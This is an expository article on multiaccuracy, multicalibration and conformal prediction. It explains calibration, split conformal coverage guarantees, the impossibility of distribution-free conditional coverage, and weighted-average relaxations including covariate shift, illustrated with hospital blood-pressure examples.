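# Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration as Relaxed Forms of Conditional Validity

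## Calibration, prediction sets and coverage

A statistical prediction is conditionally valid when its stated reliability holds for every kind of case, not only on average over all cases. Multiaccuracy and multicalibration are weaker versions of that property. Computer scientists introduced them for predicted probabilities, and later work extended them to prediction sets, which are ranges or lists of possible outcomes meant to contain the true one. The weaker versions matter because full conditional validity is hard to establish from data. A hospital would like a risk estimate that is right for each patient, but a finite sample of past patients mostly supports statements about averages.

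### Calibrated probabilities

The features $X$ of a case are whatever is known about it before the outcome $Y$ is observed, such as a patient's age and test results or this morning's air pressure. A predictor is a function $f$ that assigns each case a number $f(X)$. If $Y$ is 1 when some event happens and 0 when it does not, $f(X)$ is usually an estimate of the event's probability.

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Among the days on which a calibrated forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70%. In symbols,

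$$\mathbb{P}(Y=1 \mid f(X)=v)=v \quad \text{for every value } v \text{ that } f \text{ takes.}$$

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting, where Murphy and Winkler drew the first plots of observed frequency against forecast probability, according to *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025).

Calibration makes a forecast safe to act on, in a limited sense. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) uses the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The loss is 0.1 for carrying one on a dry day and 0.9 for going without one on a wet day. Someone who knew the true probability of rain $p$ would carry the umbrella whenever $0.1(1-p) \le 0.9p$, or equivalently $p \ge 0.1$. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast should follow the same rule with the forecast in place of $p$, even though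 the forecast may ignore most of what there is to know about the day.

Calibration is also quite a weak property. A forecaster who announces the yearly average every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no specific information about tomorrow. Two forecasters can announce 60% and 30% for the same day and both be calibrated, because each number describes a different set of days. Calibration can also hide errors, because it pools everyone who receives the same number. Gopalan and Hu describe a model of disease risk that is calibrated over the general population but miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to move the overall figures. The model is therefore unsuitable for decisions about those patients. Calibration cannot detect the problem because its definition involves only the forecast and the outcome. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) notes that Dawid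 advocated this restriction in 1984. Bringing the features back into the definition leads to multicalibration.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, the average distance between a forecast and the frequency of the event among cases with that same forecast. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, show that a tiny change in the forecasts can change this error greatly. Suppose the features determine the outcome completely and the event happens in half of all cases. A constant forecast of 50% has an error of zero. If the forecast is then changed very slightly, so that every case receives its own number, each number applies to only one kind of case, in which the event is either certain or impossible, and the error rises to one half. A predictor that outputs only a few distinct values avoids this instability.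 If it has $K$ possible outputs, each set to the frequency observed in its bin among $n$ fresh cases, its expected calibration error averages at most $\sqrt{K/2n}$, which is 0.05 for ten values and 2,000 cases.

### Split conformal prediction

For a quantity such as tomorrow's systolic blood pressure, a range is more useful than a single probability. A prediction set $C(X)$ is a set of possible outcomes, computed from the features, that should contain the true outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Here $\alpha$ is the permitted miss rate, so the target coverage is 90% when $\alpha = 0.1$.

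Split conformal prediction builds such prediction sets around any model, good or bad. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace it to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. The method relies on a conformity score $s(x,y)$, which measures how badly a candidate outcome $y$ fits the model's prediction at $x$. The name is somewhat misleading, since a high score means a poor fit, and Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022) call it a non-conformity score in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*. For numerical outcomes, the simplest choice is the absolute error $|y - f(x)|$. For categorical outcomes, one can use minus the model's estimated probability of $y$.

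The procedure also relies on quantiles. The 0.9-quantile of a list of numbers is the smallest value with at least 90% of the list at or below it, and likewise for other fractions. The steps are these:

1. Fit a model on one part of the data, choose a conformity score, and change neither afterwards.
2. Compute the scores $S_1,\dots,S_n$ of $n$ calibration cases, whose outcomes are known and which played no part in the fitting.
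3. Sort the scores and take the one of rank $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the threshold $\hat q$.
4. For a new case with features $X_{n+1}$, admit every outcome $y$ whose score $s(X_{n+1},y)$ is no higher than $\hat q$.

Suppose a model predicts blood pressure for nine calibration patients, and its absolute errors, which serve as the scores, are 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 11, 14 and 23 units. For 80% coverage, the rank is $(9 + 1) \times 0.8 = 8$, so the threshold is the eighth-smallest score, 14. If the model predicts 130 for a tenth patient, the prediction set runs from 116 to 144. For 90% coverage, the rank is 9, the threshold is 23, and the interval widens to 107 to 153. For 95% coverage, the rank is 9.5, which rounds up to 10. There is no tenth score, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible blood pressure. A finite threshold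 at 95% coverage requires at least 19 calibration cases.

Why does this work? The argument requires only that the $n$ calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution have this property. Since the model was fixed beforehand, the $n+1$ scores are exchangeable as well. Suppose for the moment that no two are equal. Then the new patient's score is equally likely to be the smallest of the ten, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. The prediction set contains the true outcome exactly when the new score is no higher than the $k$-th smallest calibration score, and that happens exactly when the new score ranks $k$-th or lower among all $n+1$. So

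$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\big)=\frac{k}{n+1}\ge 1-\alpha .$$

With nine calibration patients and rank 8, the coverage is 8/10, exactly the level requested. Rounding up adds less than one to the rank, so coverage also stays below $1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$ when the scores have a continuous distribution and therefore no ties. Ties can only raise coverage, so the lower bound holds for any score distribution.

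The coverage guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model, although a poor model produces large calibration errors and therefore wide sets. The guarantee is also distribution-free, meaning that it holds for every distribution of the data. However, the calibration cases must not be used to fit the model. If they were, their errors would tend to be smaller than a new patient's, and the new patient's score would no longer be equally likely to take each rank. An analyst loses the guarantee even by calibrating two models and keeping the one with the smaller error on the calibration set.

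The coverage probability averages over the draw of the calibration cases as well as over the new patient, but a hospital calibrates only once, and its long-run coverage may differ from the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent draws with continuous scores and $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ a whole number, the long-run coverage after a single calibration follows a Beta distribution with mean $1-\alpha$ and variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$. At a 90% target, its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration cases and just under 1 point with 999. More calibration data reduces this variation but does not make coverage more even between patients.

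### Marginal, group-conditional and conditional coverage

Suppose a hospital uses 90% prediction intervals for 1,000 patients. Of these, 800 are stable, with blood pressure that moves little from day to day, and 200 are variable. The hospital uses the absolute error as its score, so every interval has the same width. That width is generous for the stable patients, and the intervals contain the true value for 780 of them, or 97.5%. It is too narrow for the variable patients, and the intervals contain the true value for only 120 of them, or 60%. Together that makes 900 out of 1,000:

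$$0.8\times 0.975+0.2\times 0.60=0.90 .$$

The intervals have marginal coverage of exactly 90%, averaged over all cases, so they meet the guarantee of split conformal prediction. But the miss rate for variable patients is 40%, rather than the 10% implied by the interval's label. These patients make up a fifth of the total and account for 80 of the 100 misses.

Group-conditional coverage rules this out for groups listed in advance. It requires

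$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1}\in G\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

for each group $G$ on the list. With "stable" and "variable" as the groups, the hospital can get there by running the calibration separately in each, which gives the variable patients a higher threshold and wider intervals. At exactly 90% in both groups, the intervals would contain the true value for 720 stable and 180 variable patients. The total is still 900. What has changed is who bears the misses.

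The same trouble can recur one level down. Say that half of the 200 variable patients have kidney disease, and that the intervals succeed for 82 of those 100 and for 98 of the other 100. The variable group as a whole still stands at 180 out of 200, and a list containing only "stable" and "variable" will not bring the difference to light. Conditional coverage removes the dependence on a list by requiring the stated rate at every value of the features:

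$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1}=x\big)\ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for all } x.$$

Most people would take a "90% interval for this patient" to mean conditional coverage, where the interval has a 90% chance of containing the outcome given the patient's features. No distribution-free method can guarantee this with informative sets when the features vary continuously.

The difference also matters in drug discovery, an example given by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*. A prediction set for how strongly a compound binds to its target can have correct marginal coverage and still understate the uncertainty for the most promising compounds, which are the ones a laboratory will spend money on.

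A better conformity score helps and is often the first thing to try in practice. In his talk *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, Candès (2023) showed a comparison of two scores from earlier work with Romano and Sesia. Using absolute errors around a random forest's predictions gave intervals of constant length 2.91, with average coverage of 91.4%. Using distance from estimated upper and lower quantiles gave intervals whose length varied with the features, averaging 2.18, with coverage of 91.0%. Marginal coverage is so similar that it doesn't help in choosing between the two methods. The adaptive intervals are shorter on average and probably fairer to difficult cases, but the theorem behind them still guarantees only marginal coverage. If the quantile estimates are poor for some kind of patient, the calibration step does not correct for it.

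### The pinball loss

Correcting for it means letting the threshold depend on the features, and for that it helps to obtain a quantile by minimising something instead of by sorting. The pinball loss of a threshold $\theta$ on a score $S$ is

$$\ell_\alpha(\theta,S)=\max\big\{(1-\alpha)(S-\theta),\ \alpha(\theta-S)\big\}.$$

The first term is larger when the score is above the threshold, and the second is larger when it is below. When $\alpha$ is small, a threshold below the score therefore incurs a much larger loss per unit of distance than one above it. A threshold that minimises the total loss over a list of scores is a $(1-\alpha)$-quantile of the list.

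For the scores 1, 2, 4 and 10 with $\alpha=0.3$, the total loss is 9.1 at $\theta=1$, 7.3 at $\theta=2$, 5.7 at $\theta=4$ and 6.9 at $\theta=10$. The total is linear between these points, so the minimum is at 4. This is the 0.7-quantile, since three of the four scores lie at or below 4 and at most two lie at or below any smaller value. Replacing the 10 with 100 leaves the minimum at 4 but raises the mean from 4.25 to 26.75.

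When $\theta$ increases slightly, each score above it lowers the total pinball loss at rate $1-\alpha$, and each score below it raises the total at rate $\alpha$. These effects balance when a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the scores lies below $\theta$. The slope of the pinball loss therefore measures coverage error, and setting the slope to zero gives the correct coverage, up to a small discrepancy from scores exactly equal to $\theta$.

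Gibbs and colleagues use this to restate split conformal prediction. For each candidate outcome, they add its score to the $n$ calibration scores, find the constant $\theta$ that minimises the total pinball loss (the largest such constant if there are several), and admit the candidate if its score is no higher than $\theta$. This gives the same set as the sorting procedure. The method's obvious limitation in this form is that it fits one constant to everybody. A threshold with two adjustable values, one for stable patients and one for variable patients, could repair the hospital's 60%. A threshold free to take any value for any patient would reproduce the calibration scores and carry no information about a new case. The open question is how much of the gap between marginal and conditional coverage a threshold of intermediate flexibility can close with a finite sample and no assumptions about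 the distribution.

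## Why coverage cannot be guaranteed at every point

When the features vary continuously, no method can guarantee coverage at every point without assumptions about the data distribution, unless its prediction sets are nearly always too large to be useful.

### The impossibility theorem

Suppose that a method has conditional coverage for every distribution $P$ of the data, at almost every feature value $x$, where "almost every" permits exceptions with a total probability of zero. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, built on a lemma from Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, to prove a consequence for numerical outcomes. For every $P$, and for almost every $x$ that has probability zero on its own,

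$$\mathbb{P}\big(C(x)\ \text{has infinite length}\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

When the features are continuous, every single value has probability zero. A method that guaranteed 90% coverage at every point would then give nearly every patient at least a 90% chance of receiving an infinite set, where the chance is over the draw of the $n$ labelled cases the method uses. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) states the result in terms of averages, with the expected length infinite at almost every point with probability zero.

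For categorical outcomes, Vovk showed that each category belongs to the prediction set with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A 90% prediction set for ten possible diagnoses would therefore contain at least nine of the diagnoses on average.

The theorem applies to easy distributions as well as difficult ones. Even if the features are unrelated to the outcome, so that one finite interval would be right for every patient, the method must still output infinite sets, because its guarantee must also hold for other distributions that the data cannot rule out.

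### The proof

The proof constructs such a distribution. Suppose a method uses 1,000 labelled patients and guarantees 90% conditional coverage. Suppose also that, for patients in some region $E$ of the feature space, it outputs sets with total length of at most 40 units in at least 20% of draws. If the features are continuous, $E$ can be shrunk until it contains only one patient in a million. The chance that any of the 1,000 labelled patients comes from $E$ is then below 0.1%.

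Now change the distribution inside $E$ and nowhere else. Patients with these features are as rare as before, but their outcomes are spread evenly over a range of 4,000 units. More than 99.9% of the time, the sample contains nobody from $E$ and looks exactly like a sample from the original distribution. For a new patient in $E$, the method therefore still outputs a short set in at least 19.9% of draws. A set of 40 units contains at most 1% of outcomes spread over 4,000, so the miss rate in $E$ is at least

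$$0.199\times 0.99\approx 0.197 .$$

The method's guarantee of at most 0.10 miscoverage must hold for every distribution, including this one, so the guarantee is false. The same argument works for any finite length, not just 40 units, because a longer set only requires more widely spread outcomes. A method that does have this guarantee must therefore produce an infinitely long set at least 90% of the time.

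When the outcome is a category, Vovk gives every case in $E$ the same label $y$. A method that often leaves $y$ out of its sets would fail on those cases. The same argument works for a numerical outcome with a limited range. If blood pressure always lies between 50 and 250 units, the sets cannot be infinite, but their average length must be at least 180 units, which is 90% of the range.

### Features that take few values

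The proof uses continuity to shrink the region $E$. The region must have positive probability, because the guarantee does not apply to regions of probability zero, but that probability must be small enough for the sample to contain no points from it. A region containing a single feature value with substantial probability cannot be made this small. Vovk points out that a method can then calibrate only on cases with exactly that value, which gives conditional coverage and, with enough such cases, narrow sets.

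If a hospital records only sex and five age bands, there are ten kinds of patient. Running split conformal prediction separately within each kind gives conditional coverage, although Vovk advises against categories much smaller than about 100 cases.

The same problem arises with discrete features that take too many values. Twenty yes-or-no questions produce 1,048,576 combinations of answers. If these are equally common, each has a probability of about one in a million, and the calculation above applies with $E$ as a single combination. With 1,000 labelled cases, a method with 90% conditional coverage would have to output an infinite set at least 89.9% of the time. The problem depends on how many labelled cases share the new patient's features. With continuous features, none do. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) explains that the data therefore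 provide no direct information about how outcomes vary at that point.

### Coverage over every large region

A natural relaxation is to drop the requirement for single points and very small regions. Barber and colleagues study a target that requires group-conditional coverage for every region $G$ of the feature space that has probability at least $\delta$. With $\delta=0.05$, no group that makes up 5% or more of the population may have a miss rate above $\alpha$, even if nobody specified that group in advance.

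A simple way to achieve this is to require marginal coverage of $1-\alpha\delta$. The misses inside $G$ are among all the misses, so their probability is at most $\alpha\delta$. Dividing by the probability of $G$, which is at least $\delta$, gives a miss rate within $G$ of at most $\alpha$. For $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the marginal level is 99.5%. Among 1,000 patients, this means about five misses. Even if all five fell in the same group of 50, that group would still have 90% coverage.

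However, the sets are much wider. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution, a 99.5% interval is 71% longer than a 90% interval, and the difference is greater for distributions with heavier tails. A finite threshold also requires at least 199 calibration cases, up from 9.

Barber and colleagues prove that no other method does substantially better. Let $L_P(1-\alpha)$ be the shortest average length with which any sets could achieve marginal coverage $1-\alpha$ if the distribution $P$ were known. If no single feature value has positive probability, every method that meets the new target has an expected length of at least

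$$\min_{0\le c\le 1}\ \frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\,L_P(1-c\alpha\delta).$$

At $c=1$ this is $L_P(1-\alpha\delta)$, the length of the best 99.5% sets in the example. Smaller values of $c$ correspond to methods that output an empty set at random some of the time and use an even higher coverage level otherwise. This randomization can multiply the average length by no less than $1-\alpha$, a reduction of at most 10% here. With normal errors of equal spread everywhere, it gives no reduction, and the full 71% increase in length is unavoidable, even though an ordinary 90% interval around the true mean has exactly 90% coverage at every point.

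The reason is that "every region of at least this size" includes some very strange regions. Suppose the population is a list of a billion patients, no two with identical features, so that the feature values of any group of patients form a region. Consider a method whose sets hardly depend on which patients are in its sample, and suppose we mark every patient whose outcome it would miss. These patients must make up less than 5% of the list, because otherwise they would form a large enough region with no coverage at all. We then mark others until the total reaches 5%. The marked patients now form a region of probability 5%, and the method has to succeed for 90% of them, so the misses are at most a tenth of 5%, or 0.5% of the population. A sample of 1,000 from this list will almost never include the same patient twice, so it is practically indistinguishable from a sample from the continuous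 distribution that generated the list. The full proof extends this argument to sets that vary with the sample.

A rule based only on size cannot exclude a region such as "the patients whose outcomes turned out to be extreme", even though no doctor would ask for coverage over it. A usable list of regions has to be restricted in some other way, for instance to the groups in a fixed partition of the patients or to balls, which are sets of patients within some distance of a given patient.

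Barber and colleagues measure the richness of a list by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points from which the regions on the list can pick out every possible subset. For balls in a space of $d$ features, it is $d+1$. If the regions can pick out every subset of almost every set of $2n+2$ points, the lower bound above applies in full, at least for guarantees that cover all exchangeable data. If the VC dimension is well below $\delta n/\log^2 n$, a modified split conformal method gives intervals close to those it would produce if the distribution were known. This second condition is strict, since $\delta n/\log^2 n$ is only about 38 with $\delta=0.05$ and 100,000 calibration cases. The modified method gives each patient the highest threshold of any sufficiently large region that contains them, and the computation may be impractical for many lists. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional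 Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a related approach, restricting a class of weight functions instead of a list of regions, as a partial way around the impossibility theorem.

### Assumptions about the distribution

The other way to avoid the impossibility result is to require the guarantee only for some distributions. The impossibility proof relies on distributions where outcomes in a tiny region are completely unlike those of neighbouring patients. If outcomes can change only gradually with the features, such distributions are ruled out, and nearby patients provide information about a new patient.

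Lei and Wasserman use this idea by dividing the feature space into small cubes and running a conformal procedure within each. Coverage within each cube requires only independent draws. To extend coverage from cubes to single points, they assume that no part of the feature space is too sparsely populated, and that the distribution of outcomes is smooth and changes at a limited rate as the features change. They also need a condition on the shape of that distribution near the boundary of the ideal set. The largest shortfall in coverage at any point then tends to zero as the sample grows and the cubes shrink. This is asymptotic conditional coverage, which the impossibility theorem does not exclude.

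In one example, Lei and Wasserman predicted the fuel economy of about 400 cars from their horsepower. A standard linear regression, fitted after transforming the data, had reasonable overall coverage, but its prediction band was too wide for cars with little power and too narrow for powerful ones. Their method divided the range of horsepower into eight intervals and produced a band whose width changed with the spread of the data.

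That example has one feature, and progress is far slower with many. For the simplest level of smoothness in their theorem, the length by which the estimated set differs from the ideal one shrinks like

$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{1/(d+3)},$$

where $d$ is the number of features. Leaving the logarithm aside, halving the error takes 16 times as much data with one feature and 8,192 times as much with ten. Lei and Wasserman prove that no method can improve on this rate under their assumptions, and they say themselves that their bands are unsuitable for high-dimensional problems.

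Stronger assumptions give faster or even exact results. Vovk mentions a construction by McCullagh and colleagues that has exact conditional coverage in finite samples if the data follow a linear model with normal errors. *Flexible distribution-free conditional predictive bands using density estimators* (2019) cites an asymptotic result that requires the error to be independent of the features. That assumption removes most of the original problem, because a hospital's patients would not divide into stable and variable groups, and intervals of constant width would suit everyone once the model had learned the mean.

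Vovk argues that precise conditional coverage is usually out of reach and recommends aiming for approximate and asymptotic versions when there is enough data. Barber and colleagues avoid smoothness assumptions and asymptotics because they want guarantees that hold at any sample size, even if the modelling assumptions are wrong. The impossibility proof partly supports their caution because it shows that a sample cannot confirm smoothness at very small scales. It is still reasonable to believe that outcomes change gradually with many medical measurements. This would be less reasonable if, say, the hospital gave a drug to everyone above a certain blood pressure, because outcomes could then jump at the cut-off.

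### Better conformity scores

Many researchers keep the marginal guarantee and improve the conformity score, an approach that Lee and Ren contrast with controlling conditional coverage directly. The best-known example is conformalized quantile regression, the method behind the adaptive intervals in Candès's talk. In *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) define the score as how far an outcome falls outside the range between two estimated quantiles, such as the 5% and 95% quantiles. The score is negative for outcomes inside the range. If the estimated range for a patient is 110 to 150, an outcome of 157 has a score of 7 and an outcome of 130 has a score of −20. A threshold of 5 would widen this patient's interval to 105 to 155, while a negative threshold would shorten it.

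Romano and colleagues tested the method on 11 datasets with 20 random splits of each. With neural networks, its intervals averaged 1.40 in length, compared with 2.16 for intervals based on ordinary absolute errors and 1.81 for those based on errors scaled by an estimate of their local size. All three had average coverage of about 90%. The same kind of quantile network without the conformal step covered only 88.5%. These comparisons measured length and average coverage, so they are indirect evidence about coverage for particular kinds of case. Sesia and Candès (2019) proved in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* that the method is asymptotically efficient, again under additional assumptions.

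A newer method can improve almost any score, including scores for several outcomes at once. In *Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage*, Plassier, Fishkov and colleagues (2025) use part of the calibration data to estimate the score's $(1-\alpha)$-quantile at each feature value. They then divide each score by this estimate, or subtract the estimate from it, and run split conformal prediction on the remaining data. If the estimate were perfect, the adjusted scores would have the same $(1-\alpha)$-quantile everywhere, and a single threshold would work for every patient. Marginal coverage holds even if the estimate is imperfect. Under a regularity condition on the adjusted scores, the coverage error at a given point is at most the quantile estimate's error there, measured in coverage, plus terms for the estimate's average error and the finite calibration sample.

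Plassier and colleagues tested real datasets with at least two outcomes. They looked for the worst coverage in any slab of the feature space (the region between two parallel planes) that held at least a fifth of the cases. Three existing methods fell short of the target coverage on most datasets, and the adjustment improved all three. It made the median prediction set smaller but the average one larger.

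They also ran a simulation in which they knew the true quantiles and could mix noise into the estimate. With the true quantiles, coverage in the tenth of cases with the worst coverage was 90%. It fell to 84% when noise made up a third of the estimate, to 75% at two thirds, and to 59% when the estimate was entirely noise. Marginal coverage remained valid throughout, so checking average coverage would not have revealed the decline.

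## Conditional coverage as a family of weighted averages

Average coverage can hide a decline in coverage for some cases because it weights all cases equally. Giving the badly covered cases more weight would reveal the decline. Conditional coverage is equivalent to correct average coverage under every possible weighting of the cases. Distribution-free methods cannot usefully achieve this when the features are continuous, but they can aim for correct coverage under a chosen class of weightings.

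### The equivalence

A weight function $f$ is a function of the features that says how much each case counts in an average. (In coverage conditions, $f$ denotes a weight function and not a predictor.) Gibbs and colleagues start from the following fact. Coverage is exactly $1-\alpha$ at almost every feature value if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\big(\mathbf 1\{Y\in C(X)\}-(1-\alpha)\big)\big]=0\quad\text{for all measurable } f.$$

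The indicator $\mathbf 1\{Y\in C(X)\}$ is 1 if the prediction set contains the outcome and 0 otherwise. Requiring $f$ to be measurable rules out only pathological functions, and we can take $f$ to be bounded so that the average exists. At a 90% target, the inner bracket is $+0.1$ for a hit and $-0.9$ for a miss, so nine hits balance one miss.

In the hospital example, 20% of patients have variable blood pressure, and the intervals succeed for 60% of them. A weight of 1 for variable patients and 0 for everyone else gives

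$$0.2\times(0.60-0.90)=-0.06 .$$

The corresponding figure for stable patients is $0.8\times(0.975-0.90)=+0.06$. The two add up to zero, which is why the hospital's marginal coverage looks perfect.

To prove the equivalence, let $c(x)$ be the coverage at feature value $x$. Averaging first over cases with the same features turns the left-hand side into

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\big(c(X)-(1-\alpha)\big)\big].$$

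If $c(x)=1-\alpha$ almost everywhere, this weighted average is zero for every $f$. Conversely, if it is zero for every $f$, then it is zero when the weight is the coverage error itself, $f(x)=c(x)-(1-\alpha)$. With that weight, it equals the average squared coverage error. Squares are never negative, so their average can be zero only if the coverage error is zero almost everywhere.

The second half of the proof uses a weight function that is unknown in practice, since it depends on the true coverage at every point. The condition still applies to this function because it must hold for all functions.

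Shen and Yu (2026), in *Conditional Predictive Inference for General Structured Data with Group Symmetries*, prove a more general version. Nonnegative weights are enough, because any weight function is the difference of two nonnegative ones. The weights can also depend on any observed data, such as a person's position in a social network or the calibration cases themselves. Gibbs and colleagues use weights that depend only on the new case's features, so $c(x)$, like marginal coverage, averages over possible calibration samples.

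### Coverage of at least the stated rate

Most users do not mind coverage above 90%. Lee and Ren therefore work with a one-sided version, which in terms of coverage reads as follows. Coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ at almost every feature value if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\big(\mathbf 1\{Y\in C(X)\}-(1-\alpha)\big)\big]\ge 0\quad\text{for all measurable } f\ge 0 .$$

Conditional coverage implies the weighted-average condition because a nonnegative weight times a nonnegative coverage error cannot average less than zero. Conversely, suppose coverage is too low on a set of feature values with positive probability. Then for some whole number $K$, the shortfall is at least $1/K$ on a region $E$ of positive probability. A weight of 1 on $E$ and 0 elsewhere gives an average of at most $-\mathbb P(X\in E)/K$, which violates the condition.

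The weights must be nonnegative because if the inequality had to hold for both $f$ and $-f$, it would become an equation, and sets with more than the required coverage would fail. For example, at a 90% target, a set that contains every possible outcome gives $+0.1$ for the constant weight 1 but $-0.1$ for the constant weight $-1$.

### Choosing a class of weights

The relaxation replaces "all measurable $f$" with "all $f$ in a class $\mathcal F$". Lee and Ren show that most existing targets for conditional prediction have this form and differ only in $\mathcal F$. The table lists the main targets, roughly from weakest to strongest.

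| Weight functions in $\mathcal F$ | What the condition requires |
|---|---|
| Constants | Marginal coverage |
| Indicators of disjoint bins | Correct coverage in each part of a fixed partition |
| Indicators of overlapping groups | Group-conditional coverage for every group on a list |
| Linear functions of the features | Correct marginal coverage, and misses uncorrelated with each feature |
| Kernels centred on points | Correct coverage averaged over the surroundings of each point |
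| Indicators of all regions with probability at least $\delta$ | The target for which Barber and colleagues proved that sets must be very wide |
| All measurable functions | Conditional coverage |

If the equations hold for two weight functions, they also hold for any sum or multiple of them. A hospital that has exact coverage for all patients and for variable patients therefore also has it for stable patients, without a separate requirement. In one simulation, Gibbs and colleagues required correct coverage on every interval with endpoints among 0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 5. Each of these 55 intervals is a union of some of the ten shortest ones, so the 55 equations reduce to ten.

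However, sums do not produce intersections. Suppose the hospital lists "variable blood pressure" and "kidney disease" as groups, and its 90% intervals have these results:

| | Kidney disease | No kidney disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | 82 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 180 of 200 |
| Stable | 98 of 100 | 622 of 700 | 720 of 800 |
| Total | 180 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 900 of 1,000 |

Every row total and column total is exactly 90%, so the condition holds for both groups and for their complements. But patients in both groups have only 82% coverage. The hospital would have to add the intersection to its list, and the number of intersections grows very quickly with the number of characteristics.

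Linear weights can use a feature such as age without dividing it into bands. If the equations hold for the constant weight and for age, the patients whose intervals miss have the same average age as all patients. This rules out misses that become steadily more common with age, but not misses concentrated among both the youngest and the oldest patients, whose ages can average out. Adding the square of age to the class of weights would detect that pattern.

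A kernel gives the most weight to cases near a chosen point $z$ and less to those further away. The Gaussian kernel is

$$f_z(x)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-z\|^2}{2h^2}\Big),$$

where the bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly the weight falls. If age is the only feature, $z=70$ and $h=5$, a patient aged 70 has weight 1, one aged 75 has weight 0.61, and one aged 85 has weight 0.01. The condition then concerns coverage for patients of about 70. With a very large bandwidth it approaches marginal coverage, and as the bandwidth shrinks it approaches coverage at the point itself. Lee and Ren suggest that kernels may be enough in practice when the miss rate changes smoothly with the features, and that requiring the condition for all measurable functions would then be needlessly strict.

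The relaxation can also include a tolerance. Shen and Yu require the weighted average to be within $\varepsilon$ of zero. When the weight is the indicator of a group that makes up a share $\gamma$ of the population, this allows a coverage error of up to $\varepsilon/\gamma$ inside the group. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, coverage for the variable patients could be off by up to 5 percentage points. For a group of 1% of patients, the permitted error would be 100 points, so the condition would not constrain their coverage.

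Exact distribution-free methods exist for classes defined by a finite list of groups and, more generally, for linear combinations of a limited number of functions. Richer classes require some error in coverage or a weaker guarantee.

### Weights as changes in the population

A nonnegative weight function also describes a different population. Giving variable patients more weight in an average has the same effect as having more of them. If the original features have distribution $P_X$, the weight $f$ produces a new distribution in which each feature value is more or less common by the factor

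$$\frac{f(x)}{\mathbb{E}[f(X)]}.$$

Dividing the coverage equation by $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ shows that coverage in this new population must be exactly $1-\alpha$. Requiring the equation to hold for every function in a class $\mathcal F$ therefore guarantees this coverage under every covariate shift that a nonnegative function in $\mathcal F$ describes. A covariate shift changes how common different feature values are but not the distribution of outcomes given the features.

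Suppose the hospital's intervals are used at a specialist clinic where 60% of patients are variable. Variable patients are three times as common there as at the hospital, and stable patients half as common, so the weights are 3 and 0.5. Coverage at the clinic is

$$0.4\times 0.975+0.6\times 0.60=0.75 .$$

If the hospital had achieved 90% in each group, coverage would be 90% at this clinic and at any other that differed only in its mix of the two groups. The guarantee would not extend to a clinic whose variable patients were also much older, because that shift changes the mix within a group, and no combination of the two indicators describes it. It also would not extend to a clinic whose patients took a drug that the features did not record, because their outcomes could differ from those of hospital patients with the same features.

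Earlier work dealt with one shift at a time. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the analyst knows the ratio $w(x)$ of the new feature distribution to the old one, at least up to a constant factor. Each calibration score gets weight $w(X_i)$, and the new case gets a score of infinity with weight $w(X_{n+1})$. The threshold is the smallest value with at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the total weight at or below it. Coverage in the new population is then at least $1-\alpha$.

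In the earlier example with nine calibration patients, the two largest errors were 14 and 23, and the unweighted threshold for 80% coverage was 14. Suppose the two patients with these errors were variable and the other seven were stable. For a stable patient at the specialist clinic, the total weight is $7\times0.5+2\times3+0.5=10$. Errors up to 14 account for 65% of this weight and errors up to 23 account for 95%, so the threshold rises to 23. For a variable patient, the total weight is 12.5, and all nine errors account for only 76% of it. The threshold is infinite because two variable patients are too few to support an 80% guarantee at a clinic where most patients are variable.

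Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, using 5,000 random splits of the data. They simulated a shift by resampling the test cases with weights that depended on two of the five features. Ordinary split conformal prediction, with a target of 90%, averaged 90.2% coverage without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting by the true ratio brought the average back to 90.8%. However, coverage varied more from split to split than it had without the shift, because a few heavily weighted cases determined much of the result. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

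$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w(X_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2},$$

which for the nine patients above is about 4.6. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives the large-sample distribution of the coverage error after a single calibration. With equal weights, this matches the Beta distribution for ordinary split conformal prediction.

The ratio is rarely known exactly. *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings* applies the method to hospitals and estimates the weights from unlabelled patient data at both the original and the new hospital. The new hospital must therefore supply its patients' features before anyone can calibrate for it, but it doesn't have to supply outcomes.

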